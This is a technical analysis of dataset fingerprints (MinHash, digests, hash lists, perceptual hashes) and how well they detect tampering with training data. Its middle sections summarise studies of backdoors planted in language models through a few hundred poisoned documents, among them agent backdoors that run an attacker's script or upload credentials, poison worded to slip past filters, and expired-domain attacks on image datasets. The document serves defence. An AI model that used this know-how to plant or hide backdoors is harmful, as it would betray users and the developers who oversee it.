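For a mixture of a additions, d deletions and r replacements, J is (n − d − r)/(n + a + r). With 100 of each, J is 59,800/60,200, and the fingerprint has a 93% chance of changing. Aumüller and colleagues give a quicker estimate that doesn't require knowing the mixture. If two sets each have at least τ items and differ in at most α, counting each replacement as two differences, then J is at least 1 − α/τ. The expected number of mismatches, and therefore the chance of detecting the change, is then at most kα/τ. For one replacement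 among 60,000 items, the limit is 400 × 2/60,000, or 1.3%.

Small deletions usually leave the fingerprint unchanged because at most 400 of the 60,000 items supply a minimum. A new item changes the fingerprint only if its hash value is lower than every existing item's under at least one hash function. Liang and colleagues put the probability that this happens under any one function at 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of existing items.

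Increasing k is an impractical way to detect very small changes. To have a 95% chance of detecting one replaced image, the fingerprint would need about 90,000 values, which is more than the number of images. The exact digest detects the same change with 32 bytes. Because the threshold is a proportion, more altered items can go undetected in larger datasets. In a corpus of 10 million documents, for example, 0.75% is 75,000 documents.

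### Interpreting zero, one or several mismatches

If all 400 positions match, the user can be 95% confident that the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, is below 0.75%. For the MNIST training set, this rules out more than about 450 additions or 225 replacements at that confidence level. A change to ten images, however, would usually leave the fingerprint the same. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the data are unchanged, which also depends on how likely tampering was in the first place.

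One mismatch proves that something changed but gives little idea of how much. A single added image could cause it, although that is unlikely. The 95% upper limit on 1 − J is about 1.2%, which corresponds to roughly 700 additions. The estimate becomes more useful with more mismatches. For example, 40 mismatches give an estimated similarity of 90%, with a margin of about 3 points.

The mismatched values can also prove that items were added or removed, whereas the similarity estimate only counts matches and cannot tell the two apart. If the value at some position is smaller in the new fingerprint, the new dataset must contain an item that the old one did not. In the earlier example with seven items, the first value fell from 2 to 0 because item 7 had been added. If the value is larger, the item that supplied the old minimum must be gone.

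### What these figures assume

The formulas treat the changes as independent of the hash functions. This is reasonable for accidental corruption, routine edits and attackers who don't know about the fingerprint, but not for adaptive modification, in which someone chooses the changes based on the hash functions.

Datasig uses the same hash functions on every run, so it either always detects a given set of 60 replacements or always misses it. The 55% chance of detection is the share of such sets that the fingerprint would reveal. A second fingerprint with new, independent hash functions could detect a change that the first missed, but someone would have to compute it from the original data as well as the copy.

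The hash functions must also give each item an equal chance of supplying the minimum. *On the k-Independence Required by Linear Probing and Minwise Independence* (Pătrașcu and Thorup, 2013) states that if each item's chance can be off by a fraction ε, the probability of a match can be off by the same fraction. Using more functions of the same kind reduces the random error but not this bias.

A small bias in the hash function weakens detection only modestly. A mismatch occurs when the item with the smallest value belongs to only one of the datasets. If each such item is up to 10% less likely to have the smallest value than it would be without bias, the probability of a mismatch also falls by up to 10%, and the detection threshold for additions to MNIST rises from about 450 items to about 500. Identical datasets still match perfectly, because even a poor hash function always gives the same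 item the same value.

Some fast hash functions can be much worse than this. Pătrașcu and Thorup prove that for a popular scheme called multiply-shift, there are datasets on which the error ε grows with the logarithm of the number of items. They cite a similar result for the simple linear functions used in the worked example, although Broder found such functions likely to suffice in practice. Thorup later showed that a fingerprint made of the smallest several values of a single function performs well even if the function is weak, as long as the fingerprint keeps enough values. This may be useful to Trail of Bits, which is considering single-function variants. Datasig currently uses a keyed form of SHA, a family of cryptographic hash functions designed to have no such patterns, so bias is unlikely to matter for ordinary data.

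Finally, the formulas assume that both versions of the dataset were serialised in the same way. The number of mismatched hashes can help to check this, because a different encoding usually changes every item and leaves almost no matches, while tampering with a few hundred items leaves nearly all the hashes matching.

### Why the size of a change does not show whether it is harmful

Even a perfect measurement of J would not distinguish tampering from maintenance, because J depends on how many items changed, regardless of their content. If the labels are hashed with the images, a publisher who corrects 225 wrong labels in the MNIST training set and an attacker who flips 225 correct ones both lower J to 99.25%. In either case, the fingerprint has a 95% chance of changing and the number of mismatches follows the same distribution, so any alarm threshold will flag the publisher as often as the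 attacker.

Relabelling trucks as cars in Dahme's traffic recordings changed at most 48 of about 9,600 items, which a 400-value fingerprint would detect up to 98% of the time. But the fingerprint would change in the same way if someone had corrected the labels of 48 trucks that had been mislabelled as cars.

Harmless changes can also be much larger than harmful ones. Adding 6,000 new, correctly labelled digits to the MNIST training set would lower J to 91%. The 200 synthetic images that Li and colleagues added lowered J only to 99.7%, but clearly reduced the network's accuracy. A tool that accepted any dataset with J above 90%, to allow the harmless update, would also accept the poisoned one.

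Subtracting the expected change doesn't solve the problem, because the number of mismatches varies by chance. Suppose a publisher announces that it has added 3,158 items to a dataset of 60,000, which lowers J to 95%. A user who has only the old fingerprint should expect about 20 mismatches, but chance alone will often produce anything from 12 to 28. To keep false alarms below 5%, the user would have to raise an alarm only at 28 or more mismatches. The user would then have a 95% chance of noticing an attack only if it added about 3,000 further items, compared with 450 when the reference fingerprint comes from the same version of the dataset.

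In this example, it helps to check whether each mismatched value rose or fell. If the publisher only added items, no value should have risen. If an attacker replaced 225 of the original items during the update, there is a 76% chance that at least one value would rise, which would prove that an item had disappeared. This check works only because the publisher's announcement rules out deletions, and it would not expose an attacker who only added items.

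It is better for the publisher to issue a new digest and fingerprint with every release. The user can then compare the copy with the version it is supposed to be, and any mismatch is unexpected. A match does not show that the publisher's own changes were harmless. To check that, someone has to identify the changed items, for instance from a hash list, and examine them.

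## Backdoors planted with 250 documents

A fingerprint of 400 values reliably detects a change only if it affects at least about 0.75% of the dataset. Planting a backdoor in a language model appears to take a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. In experiments published in October 2025, 250 documents were enough in training sets of very different sizes. Those 250 documents make up a smaller share of a larger training set, so they are less likely to change its fingerprint.

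### The experiments

The 250-document figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Each model size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule for the most efficient amount of training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

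The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

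With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Charts that Anthropic published alongside the study show that the trigger had no effect on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models until they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which their output deteriorated sharply. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250 documents.

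The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

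Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, so these results may not extend to harder ones. Nobody knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant above 13 billion parameters. Developers also train a model further before releasing it, and in the researchers' tests the backdoors from pretraining did not survive this. Those tests used fairly small models, so the finding may not hold for large ones. More training on clean data also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

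The study also assumed that the poisoned documents reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that 0.13% of comments posted on web pages would get through the crawling and filtering that produce a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to post on about 190,000 pages. Allowing for a lower success rate, they put the number at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Deduplication, which the section on text corpora covers, might also remove near-identical comments.

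### Harder targets

An attacker is more likely to want a model that does something useful on command than one that writes gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor in an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", which was supposed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained each model in three further stages on clean data.

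The backdoor survived at a poison rate of 0.1%. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate over 32 attempts was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model.

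The attack's success also depended on how the poisoned documents were written. Documents that showed an example conversation with the trigger and the malicious command had a success rate of 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the best design. The successful documents stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, so a filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss them.

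This attack used far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens. In five runs with 250 documents, the backdoor never worked. The largest model responded to the rare string on 1.4% of requests with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. But Hu and colleagues ran these smaller doses only once each, and results vary a lot by chance. The 1.7-billion model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents in a smaller corpus, while its three runs with ten times as many reached at most 9.4%. The minimum number of documents for this kind of backdoor is therefore uncertain and might be well below 500,000.

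In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the share did affect secrecy. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 successful backdoors were also triggered by more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise.

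An attacker can also spread the poison over several stages of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A second stage of training on clean preference data (pairs of answers marked as better and worse) reduced this to nearly zero. But poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 23 examples, and 1% of the preference pairs made a small model comply with all such requests. Poisoning only the preference pairs, at 1.5%, gave a compliance rate of 92.8%.

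A 400-value fingerprint would have about a 53% chance of detecting the 23 altered examples among 24,500, and a 99.97% chance of detecting a preference dataset with 1% of its pairs replaced. If the developer instead fingerprinted all the training data as a single set of 100 million items, the chance of detecting the 23 examples would fall to about 0.02%. Each stage of training should therefore have its own fingerprint. A fingerprint would not help against the credential attack, however large the change, because the attacker publishes the model and would also describe its training data.

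### How long the fingerprint must be

Suppose a publisher releases a corpus of 100 million documents with its fingerprint, and someone then adds 250 poisoned documents to a copy. The Jaccard similarity between the two versions is 100,000,000/100,000,250, or 99.99975%. The chance that at least one of the fingerprint's 400 values differs, revealing the change, is about 1 in 1,000.

The miss probability, J^k, also gives the number of values needed for 95% detection. With n original documents and m additions:

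(n/(n + m))^k = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives k = ln 20 / ln(1 + m/n). The logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, and ln(1 + m/n) is very close to m/n when m is much smaller than n. The result is a simple rule:

k ≈ 3n/m

For 250 additions to 100 million documents, k is about 1.2 million, so the fingerprint takes up 9.6 megabytes at 8 bytes per value. The table applies the rule to the amounts of poison in the pretraining experiments, with the corpus fixed at 100 million documents for comparison.

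| Poisoned documents added | Result in the experiments | Detection with 400 values | Values needed for 95% detection | Fingerprint size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish backdoor works, agent backdoor fails | 0.1% | 1.2 million | 9.6 megabytes |
| 2,500 | Traces of an agent backdoor | 1% | 120,000 | 960 kilobytes |
| 50,000 | Agent backdoor, from under 1% to 21% success | 18% | 6,000 | 48 kilobytes |
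| 500,000 | Agent backdoor, up to 93% success | 86% | 600 | 4.8 kilobytes |

The strongest agent backdoor needs so many documents that a slightly longer version of Datasig's fingerprint would usually reveal it. Detecting the gibberish backdoor would require a fingerprint 3,000 times as long.

To detect 250 added documents, a fingerprint needs about 1.2% as many values as the dataset has documents, so k must grow in proportion to n. A fixed-length fingerprint therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who needs only a fixed number of documents.

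The rule also depends on how the attacker divides the poison among documents. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer. Datasig hashes each document as one item regardless of length, so the longer page would still count as one addition. Detecting it with 95% probability would take 300 million values, three times the number of documents. The experiments did not test whether one long document works as well as 250 short ones.

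A longer fingerprint helps only if the poison arrives after the publisher has computed the reference, for example on a tampered mirror or through an expired web domain an attacker has bought. Poisoned comments posted before the crawl are already in the reference, so they cause no mismatches. The reference must also come from the same release, because the three mismatches that 250 poisoned documents cause could not be told apart from those caused by a routine update.

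### Hashing each document only once

Computing a fingerprint of 1.2 million values for a dataset of 100 million documents requires 120 trillion hash computations if each value has its own hash function. At 10 million per second, that would take about 139 days. Variants of MinHash that use a single hash function need 100 million computations, which would take ten seconds at the same speed. Reading and serialising the documents takes extra time with every method.

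Broder's 1997 paper describes a variant that uses a single hash function and keeps the k smallest values. According to *HyperMinHash*, the work grows with n log k instead of n times k, where the log k factor comes from keeping the list in order. In practice, most documents require only one comparison, because their hash is larger than everything on the list. If the documents come in random order, only about 6.5 million of the 100 million would enter a list of 1.2 million.

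The list detects new documents as well as 1.2 million separate hash functions would. It covers the lowest 1.2% of all hash values, so each new document has a 1.2% chance of appearing in it. The chance that none of 250 new documents appears is 0.988 to the power 250, or about 5%.

The program can also use one-permutation hashing, which uses part of each hash value to assign each document to one of k buckets, then keeps the smallest value in each bucket. The program doesn't have to keep the values in order, so the work grows only with n. A user compares two fingerprints by counting the buckets whose values match, as with ordinary MinHash. *HyperMinHash* describes this as the version most often used in practice.

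If the first bits of the hash choose the bucket, the number of buckets has to be a power of two. A fingerprint with 2^20 buckets (about 1.05 million) would detect the 250 additions 93% of the time, and one with 2^21 (about 2.1 million) would detect them more than 99% of the time. The method needs many more documents than buckets, or some buckets will be empty. With 100 million documents, each of 1.05 million buckets receives about 95 on average, but a fine-tuning set of 1,000 examples would leave about 8% of 400 buckets empty. The comparison has to treat empty buckets separately, because two empty buckets are not evidence of shared data.

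The publisher can keep every hash below a fixed threshold, such as the lowest 1.2% of the range of hash values, instead of choosing k. For 100 million documents, the list would contain about 1.2 million hashes, give or take one or two thousand by chance. The list grows with the corpus, so each added document has a 1.2% chance of appearing in it whatever the corpus size, and 250 additions have a 95% chance of being noticed. The publisher can therefore decide how many poisoned documents to guard against without knowing how large the corpus will become.

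The result is a random sample of a hash list. A user who finds a new hash in the sample can search the downloaded copy for the document that produced it and read that document. With 250 additions, the sample would include about three such documents. In the gibberish attack, the added documents would all contain the same trigger, so a text search for it could then find the rest.

All three variants produce a fingerprint in a different format from Datasig's, so users could not compare it with one made by separate functions.

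### Why deletions are difficult

Corpora also shrink, for instance when a publisher removes personal information or copyrighted text. To add a document to an existing fingerprint, the program hashes the document and replaces any stored value that is larger than the corresponding new one, without reading the rest of the data.

Deleting a document can require a complete rescan. In the earlier worked example, the smallest value of dataset A under h₄ was 1, from item 5. Without item 5, the smallest value is 2, from item 2, but the fingerprint doesn't record that, so the program has to hash every remaining item again to find it.

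Longer fingerprints need more frequent rescans. For a dataset of 100 million documents, about one deletion in 250,000 removes a stored minimum if the fingerprint has 400 values, and about one in 84 does if it has 1.2 million. A publisher could batch deletions and recompute the fingerprint once per release. This would be reasonable with a single hash function but infeasible with 1.2 million.

*Maintaining k-MinHash Signatures over Fully-Dynamic Data Streams with Recovery* (Clementi, Gualà and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of rescans by storing spare values. For each hash function, the program keeps several small values instead of one, and when a deletion removes the smallest, the next smallest takes its place. Keeping a fixed number of spares would not work, because replacing a lost spare would need a rescan. The program therefore keeps only the values below a threshold, lets the number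 of spares fall, and rescans the full dataset when none are left.

The fingerprint is always identical to one computed from scratch, but memory and average time per update grow by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible items. The publisher must also keep the original data for occasional rescans.

Deletions are easier to handle with a single-function fingerprint. If the program keeps the k smallest values and loses one, the remaining k − 1 are still the smallest in the dataset. A publisher who starts with 1.3 million values could delete about 7.7 million random documents before the list fell to 1.2 million. After a deletion, the program must not fill the gap with a new document whose hash is larger than the old cut-off, because documents it rejected earlier might have smaller hashes.

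With a fixed threshold, the program never needs to rescan the corpus. It hashes the deleted document and, if the value is below the threshold, removes that value from the list. But if the corpus contains two copies of a document and the publisher deletes one, the hash should stay, so the program has to store a count beside each value.

One-permutation hashing has the same problem as ordinary MinHash. When a bucket loses its smallest value, the program has to find all the other documents that belong in that bucket.

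### Storage compared with a digest and a hash list

For the corpus of 100 million documents, the records compare as follows:

| Record | Size | Chance of detecting 250 additions | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact digest | 32 bytes | Practically 100% | Something changed |
| 400-value fingerprint | 3.2 kilobytes | 0.1% | Rough overlap |
| 1.2-million-value fingerprint | 9.6 megabytes | 95% | More precise overlap, and about three of the new documents |
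| Hash list | 3.2 gigabytes | Practically 100% | All 250 new documents |

The long fingerprint is 300,000 times the size of the digest and worse at detecting the change. Its size is reasonable only compared with the hash list, which is more than 300 times larger. Someone who can download 100 million documents can probably download 3.2 gigabytes of hashes, so the fingerprint is mainly useful when someone is keeping records of many datasets or when the publisher does not want to release the full list.

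Storing only the last byte of each minimum would shrink the fingerprint to 1.2 megabytes. About one in 256 pairs of different minima would then look the same, which would hide a few mismatches but never create false ones. However, as *HyperMinHash* explains, the shortened values no longer show which of two minima is smaller, so two datasets' fingerprints can't be merged into one for the combined data. The paper's method still allows merging because it rounds each value in a way that preserves more detail for smaller numbers. With 16 bits per value, that fingerprint would take up 2.4 megabytes.

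A different kind of record for comparing two versions of the same corpus is far smaller. *HyperMinHash* cites methods that need less space the more similar the datasets are, and *Efficient Similarity Search in Dynamic Data Streams* (2016) mentions one that also handles deletions well. In its basic form, a hash function assigns each document +1 or −1, and the program adds up these values over the whole dataset. Documents in both versions contribute equally to both totals, so the difference between the totals comes only from documents that someone added or removed. The square of that difference is, on average, the number of such documents.

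One total gives a very rough estimate, but 400 totals with different assignments would estimate the 250 additions with a typical error of about 18. At 4 bytes each, the totals take up 1.6 kilobytes. A 512-bit hash provides enough signs for all 400, so the program still hashes each document only once. It handles a deletion by subtracting the document's signs.

Such totals could replace the 9.6-megabyte fingerprint for measuring small changes between releases, and unlike MinHash, they count repeated documents. But they do not contain hashes of individual documents, so they cannot help find the poisoned ones. MinHash is still better for datasets that have little in common, where its error is smallest.

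## Image datasets whose files change after publication

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. LAION, a German non-profit that released several of the largest lists, says in *Questions, answered* that it analysed the photos and then discarded them.

Two people who download images from the same list of URLs a year apart will get different data even without an attack, because websites close, resize their pictures or save them in another format. A fingerprint made from exact file hashes changes in all of these cases, which makes a real attack hard to notice.

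### Buying expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that such an attack is cheap. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The new owner can then serve any picture at the addresses the dataset still lists, but can't change the captions, which are part of the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and later users see different content at the same address.

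Every domain in ten datasets was looked up in 2022 to find those that had expired and were for sale, and three newer datasets were added later. The last column shows the minimum share of each dataset that an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most entries per dollar.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
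| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
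| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. An attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of COYO-700M for $1,000 on the day it was released, because collecting the links had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

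Replacing a very small share of a dataset's images can be enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing only entries on domains they could have bought. An image-recognition model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of attempts. In a second experiment, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time. A 400-value MinHash fingerprint would have about a 0.2% chance of revealing 1,000 replacements among 408 million images, even if no other file had changed.

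The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset to find out whether people still downloaded these lists. They logged the requests for a year, answering each with an error message, and counted at least 29 downloads of CC-3M a month. They also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none. In CC-3M, only one domain had both a new owner and visibly different images, and it belonged to a domain trader who returned an advertisement for every image.

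### A hash for each image

Carlini and colleagues propose that publishers add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the list, so the downloading program can discard files that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning if the publisher hashed the images before the attacker replaced them.

However, enforcing the hashes also discards every picture that a website has resized, cropped or saved again. The researchers compared the original CC-3M files from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Enforcing the hashes would therefore have cut the dataset to a third of its original size. Since the search for attacks found nothing malicious, nearly all of the 1.8 million rejected images were probably harmless from a security standpoint. Some rejections would still have improved the training data by removing images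 that no longer matched their captions, such as advertisements that had replaced the original pictures.

Someone also has to check the hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub already came with cryptographic hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset verified the hashes. They added a verification option to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests they logged. After their warning, the publishers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets released SHA-256 hashes.

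A hash list can't detect poison added before the publisher computes the hashes. The same paper describes a second attack, frontrunning, which exploits Wikipedia's predictable schedule for saving copies of its articles. A malicious edit made just before the save stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia had no other defences. They suggest saving articles in random order, or delaying the copy's release by a day so that it can include moderators' corrections.

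### What publishers do in 2025 and 2026

LAION still distributes links, and Re-LAION-5B, the current version of its largest list, has 5.5 billion of them. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes the entries as an address together with a hash of the image file. LAION (2024) says it computed MD5 hashes of the images in early 2023, in response to the work of Carlini and colleagues, to keep replaced images out of training sets.

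MD5 is outdated, and anyone can now construct two files with the same MD5 hash. But matching the hash of an existing picture is much harder, so the weakness would mainly help an attacker who had also made the original picture. The date of the hashes may matter more. LAION had discarded its photos and collected its links from web crawls up to September 2022. If it computed the hashes from a new download, any picture that someone had swapped in before that download would pass the hash check.

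The hashes also helped find abuse images. Child-protection organisations gave LAION 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION compared these, and further hashes from a Stanford researcher, with its own and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It calls this number an upper bound on the links to known abuse images. That is reasonable for identical files, but, as in CC-3M, exact matching misses resized copies because their hashes differ, so links to those copies would stay in the list.

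Image links also stop working over time. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports on failed downloads from CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links. The Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had records of 21.3% of a sample of 1,000 failed links, most of them first archived before 2022. The missing images were on average slightly larger than those still available and showed slightly more faces, so the remaining images are not quite a random sample. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl of links from the related DataComp project that retrieved 76.1% of about 372 million images. Only 39.6% passed checks on decoding and quality, mostly because the images were too small.

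*Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a disaster-photo dataset that is still distributed as links. Some servers returned error pages as if they were images. The downloading program replaced each failed link with another from the remaining 1.7 million until it had 100,000 intact pictures. Anyone who repeats this a year later will get a different 100,000, so a fingerprint of one copy can't be used as the reference for another.

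Other publishers have started to host the images themselves. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) released 103.8 million images as files. About 90 million came from existing collections such as LAION and COYO, and image generators made the rest. A user can check such a release with an ordinary digest, because the files no longer depend on outside websites. But the team downloaded its sources between 2022 and 2025, so any image an attacker had replaced before the download could be in the release.

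### Exact fingerprints of a dataset downloaded again

The CC-3M figures show how harmless changes to a dataset affect its fingerprint. The reference in the table is the original download from 2018, and the similarity is calculated from the number of files that the other copy shares with it.

| Copy from 2023 | Images in the copy | Jaccard similarity | Expected matches out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
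| Everything still online | 2.9 million | 22% | 86 |
| Only files with the original hash | 1.1 million | 33% | 133 |
| Everything online, if no file had changed | 2.9 million | 88% | 352 |

The similarity in the first row is only 22%, although most of the pictures may look the same as before. If an attacker then spent $1,000 on expired domains and added about 2,600 poisoned images to this copy, the similarity would fall by another 0.01 percentage points. The fingerprint would not reveal the attack, because the estimate from 400 values has a standard deviation of about 2 points. Increasing k wouldn't help, since nobody knows exactly how much harmless change to expect.

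LAION-400M changed even faster. Carlini and colleagues compared its images at release in November 2021 with those they downloaded in April 2022 and found that 175 million of the 408 million had visibly or measurably changed. An exact fingerprint would therefore have shown a similarity of 40% or less after five months.

A user can also cause a mismatch by accident. According to its documentation, img2dataset by default resizes every picture to 256 by 256 pixels and adds white borders. If two people download identical files but choose different sizes, almost every stored file will differ. Datasig hashes each item exactly, so it would estimate the similarity of the two datasets at about zero. The program has to check the hash of each downloaded file before resizing it. A fingerprint is useful only with a record of the settings.

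One partial solution is to hash the decoded image instead of the file. *Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) does this for brain scans. The program loads each scan, puts it in a standard orientation, writes out the brightness values in a fixed number format and applies SHA-256 to the result. Two files with the same values have the same hash even if their compression or descriptive headers differ, but changing even one value changes the hash.

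Decoded pixel values are a good canonical form for images in lossless formats. They don't help with most pictures on the web, because resizing a photo or saving it again as a JPEG slightly changes many pixel values. Recognising those copies requires a hash that ignores small differences.

### How perceptual hashing works

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that describes roughly what a picture looks like, so similar-looking pictures receive similar strings. The widely used pHash is one example. Aubin and colleagues computed it for every image in MONET as follows:

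1. Convert the picture to greyscale and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Each pattern has a number for its strength.
3. Keep the 64 numbers for the broadest patterns and discard the rest.
4. Find the median of the 64 numbers, then write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others.

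The result is 64 bits, or 8 bytes, the same size as one value in a fingerprint. To compare two pictures, a program counts the positions at which their 64 bits differ, which is called the Hamming distance. If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the program treats the pictures as copies.

The last step accounts for much of the tolerance. Suppose a picture had only four numbers, 200, 90, 60 and 180. Their median is 135, so the hash is 1001. If saving the picture again changes the numbers to 197, 94, 61 and 176, the median and the hash stay the same. The last number could even fall from 180 to 150 without changing any bit. JPEG compression mostly affects fine detail, which the third step has already discarded, but cropping moves everything in the picture and so changes the broad patterns too.

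Chen, Gan and Yu (2024), in *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia*, describe two properties a perceptual hash needs. Robustness means the hash stays stable when someone processes the picture without changing its content, and discrimination means different pictures get clearly different hashes. Improving one generally worsens the other.

### Measured error rates

Whether an image's hash still matches after the file changes depends heavily on the type of change. *ReuScope* (2026) reports a test of two 64-bit hashes, used together, on 50 frames from medical capsule cameras. Every frame still matched its original after JPEG compression or resizing. Only five matched after a rotation of 5 degrees, and none did after a rotation of 10 degrees or any of the crops. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), two scans of the same page often differ so much in noise and distortion that perceptual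 hashing misses the match.

In the largest recent test, reported in *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans from 1,034 public datasets. They shrank each scan to a grid of 16 by 16 by 16 points and recorded whether each point was brighter than the median, which gives 4,096 bits. They counted two scans as copies if at most 100 bits differed. Of 1,000 flagged pairs they checked by hand, 989 were duplicates. But 974 of 4,000 unflagged pairs were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions of the same scan. Cutting off extreme brightness values has little effect on the hash, but cropping, flipping or rotating a scan can change it.

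A low threshold suited these scans because the team wanted few false alarms, but on some other datasets even a low threshold produces many. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) tested a 64-bit hash on chest X-rays with a commonly used threshold of five bits, and the hash flagged 93% of the test images as copies of training images. Chest X-rays all have the same layout, so a hash that records little else barely distinguishes one patient from another. Aubin and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary photos. At a distance of one bit, pHash grouped a shoe with an SD card because both were single objects in the middle of a white background.

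To deal with crops and flips, Aubin and colleagues added a neural network trained to recognise copied pictures. It removed 5.22 million near-duplicates that remained after pHash. It also made mistakes, such as matching two bar charts that had the same design but entirely different data.

### Poisons that keep the same hash

pHash's tolerance of small changes is a weakness for detecting poisoned data, because backdoor patches and clean-label changes can be very small. Aubin and colleagues list small overlays, compression and resizing among the changes that pHash tolerates. A patch in one corner could therefore leave all 64 bits the same. If so, neither a list of perceptual hashes nor a fingerprint built from them would reveal the patch, though SHA-256 always would.

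COYO-700M comes with a pHash for each image, so a user could accept changed files whose pHash is still close to the published one. In CC-3M, this kind of check might have kept many of the 1.8 million files that exact hashing rejected. But Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it, because an attacker could adjust a poisoned image until it passes.

Published tests mostly measure the opposite attack, in which someone alters a known picture so that it no longer matches. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested eight perceptual hashes based on neural networks:

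| Average over eight hashes | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who knows the hash function | 98.6% escape detection | 11.8% |
| Attacker without access to its workings | 20.6% | 1.3% |

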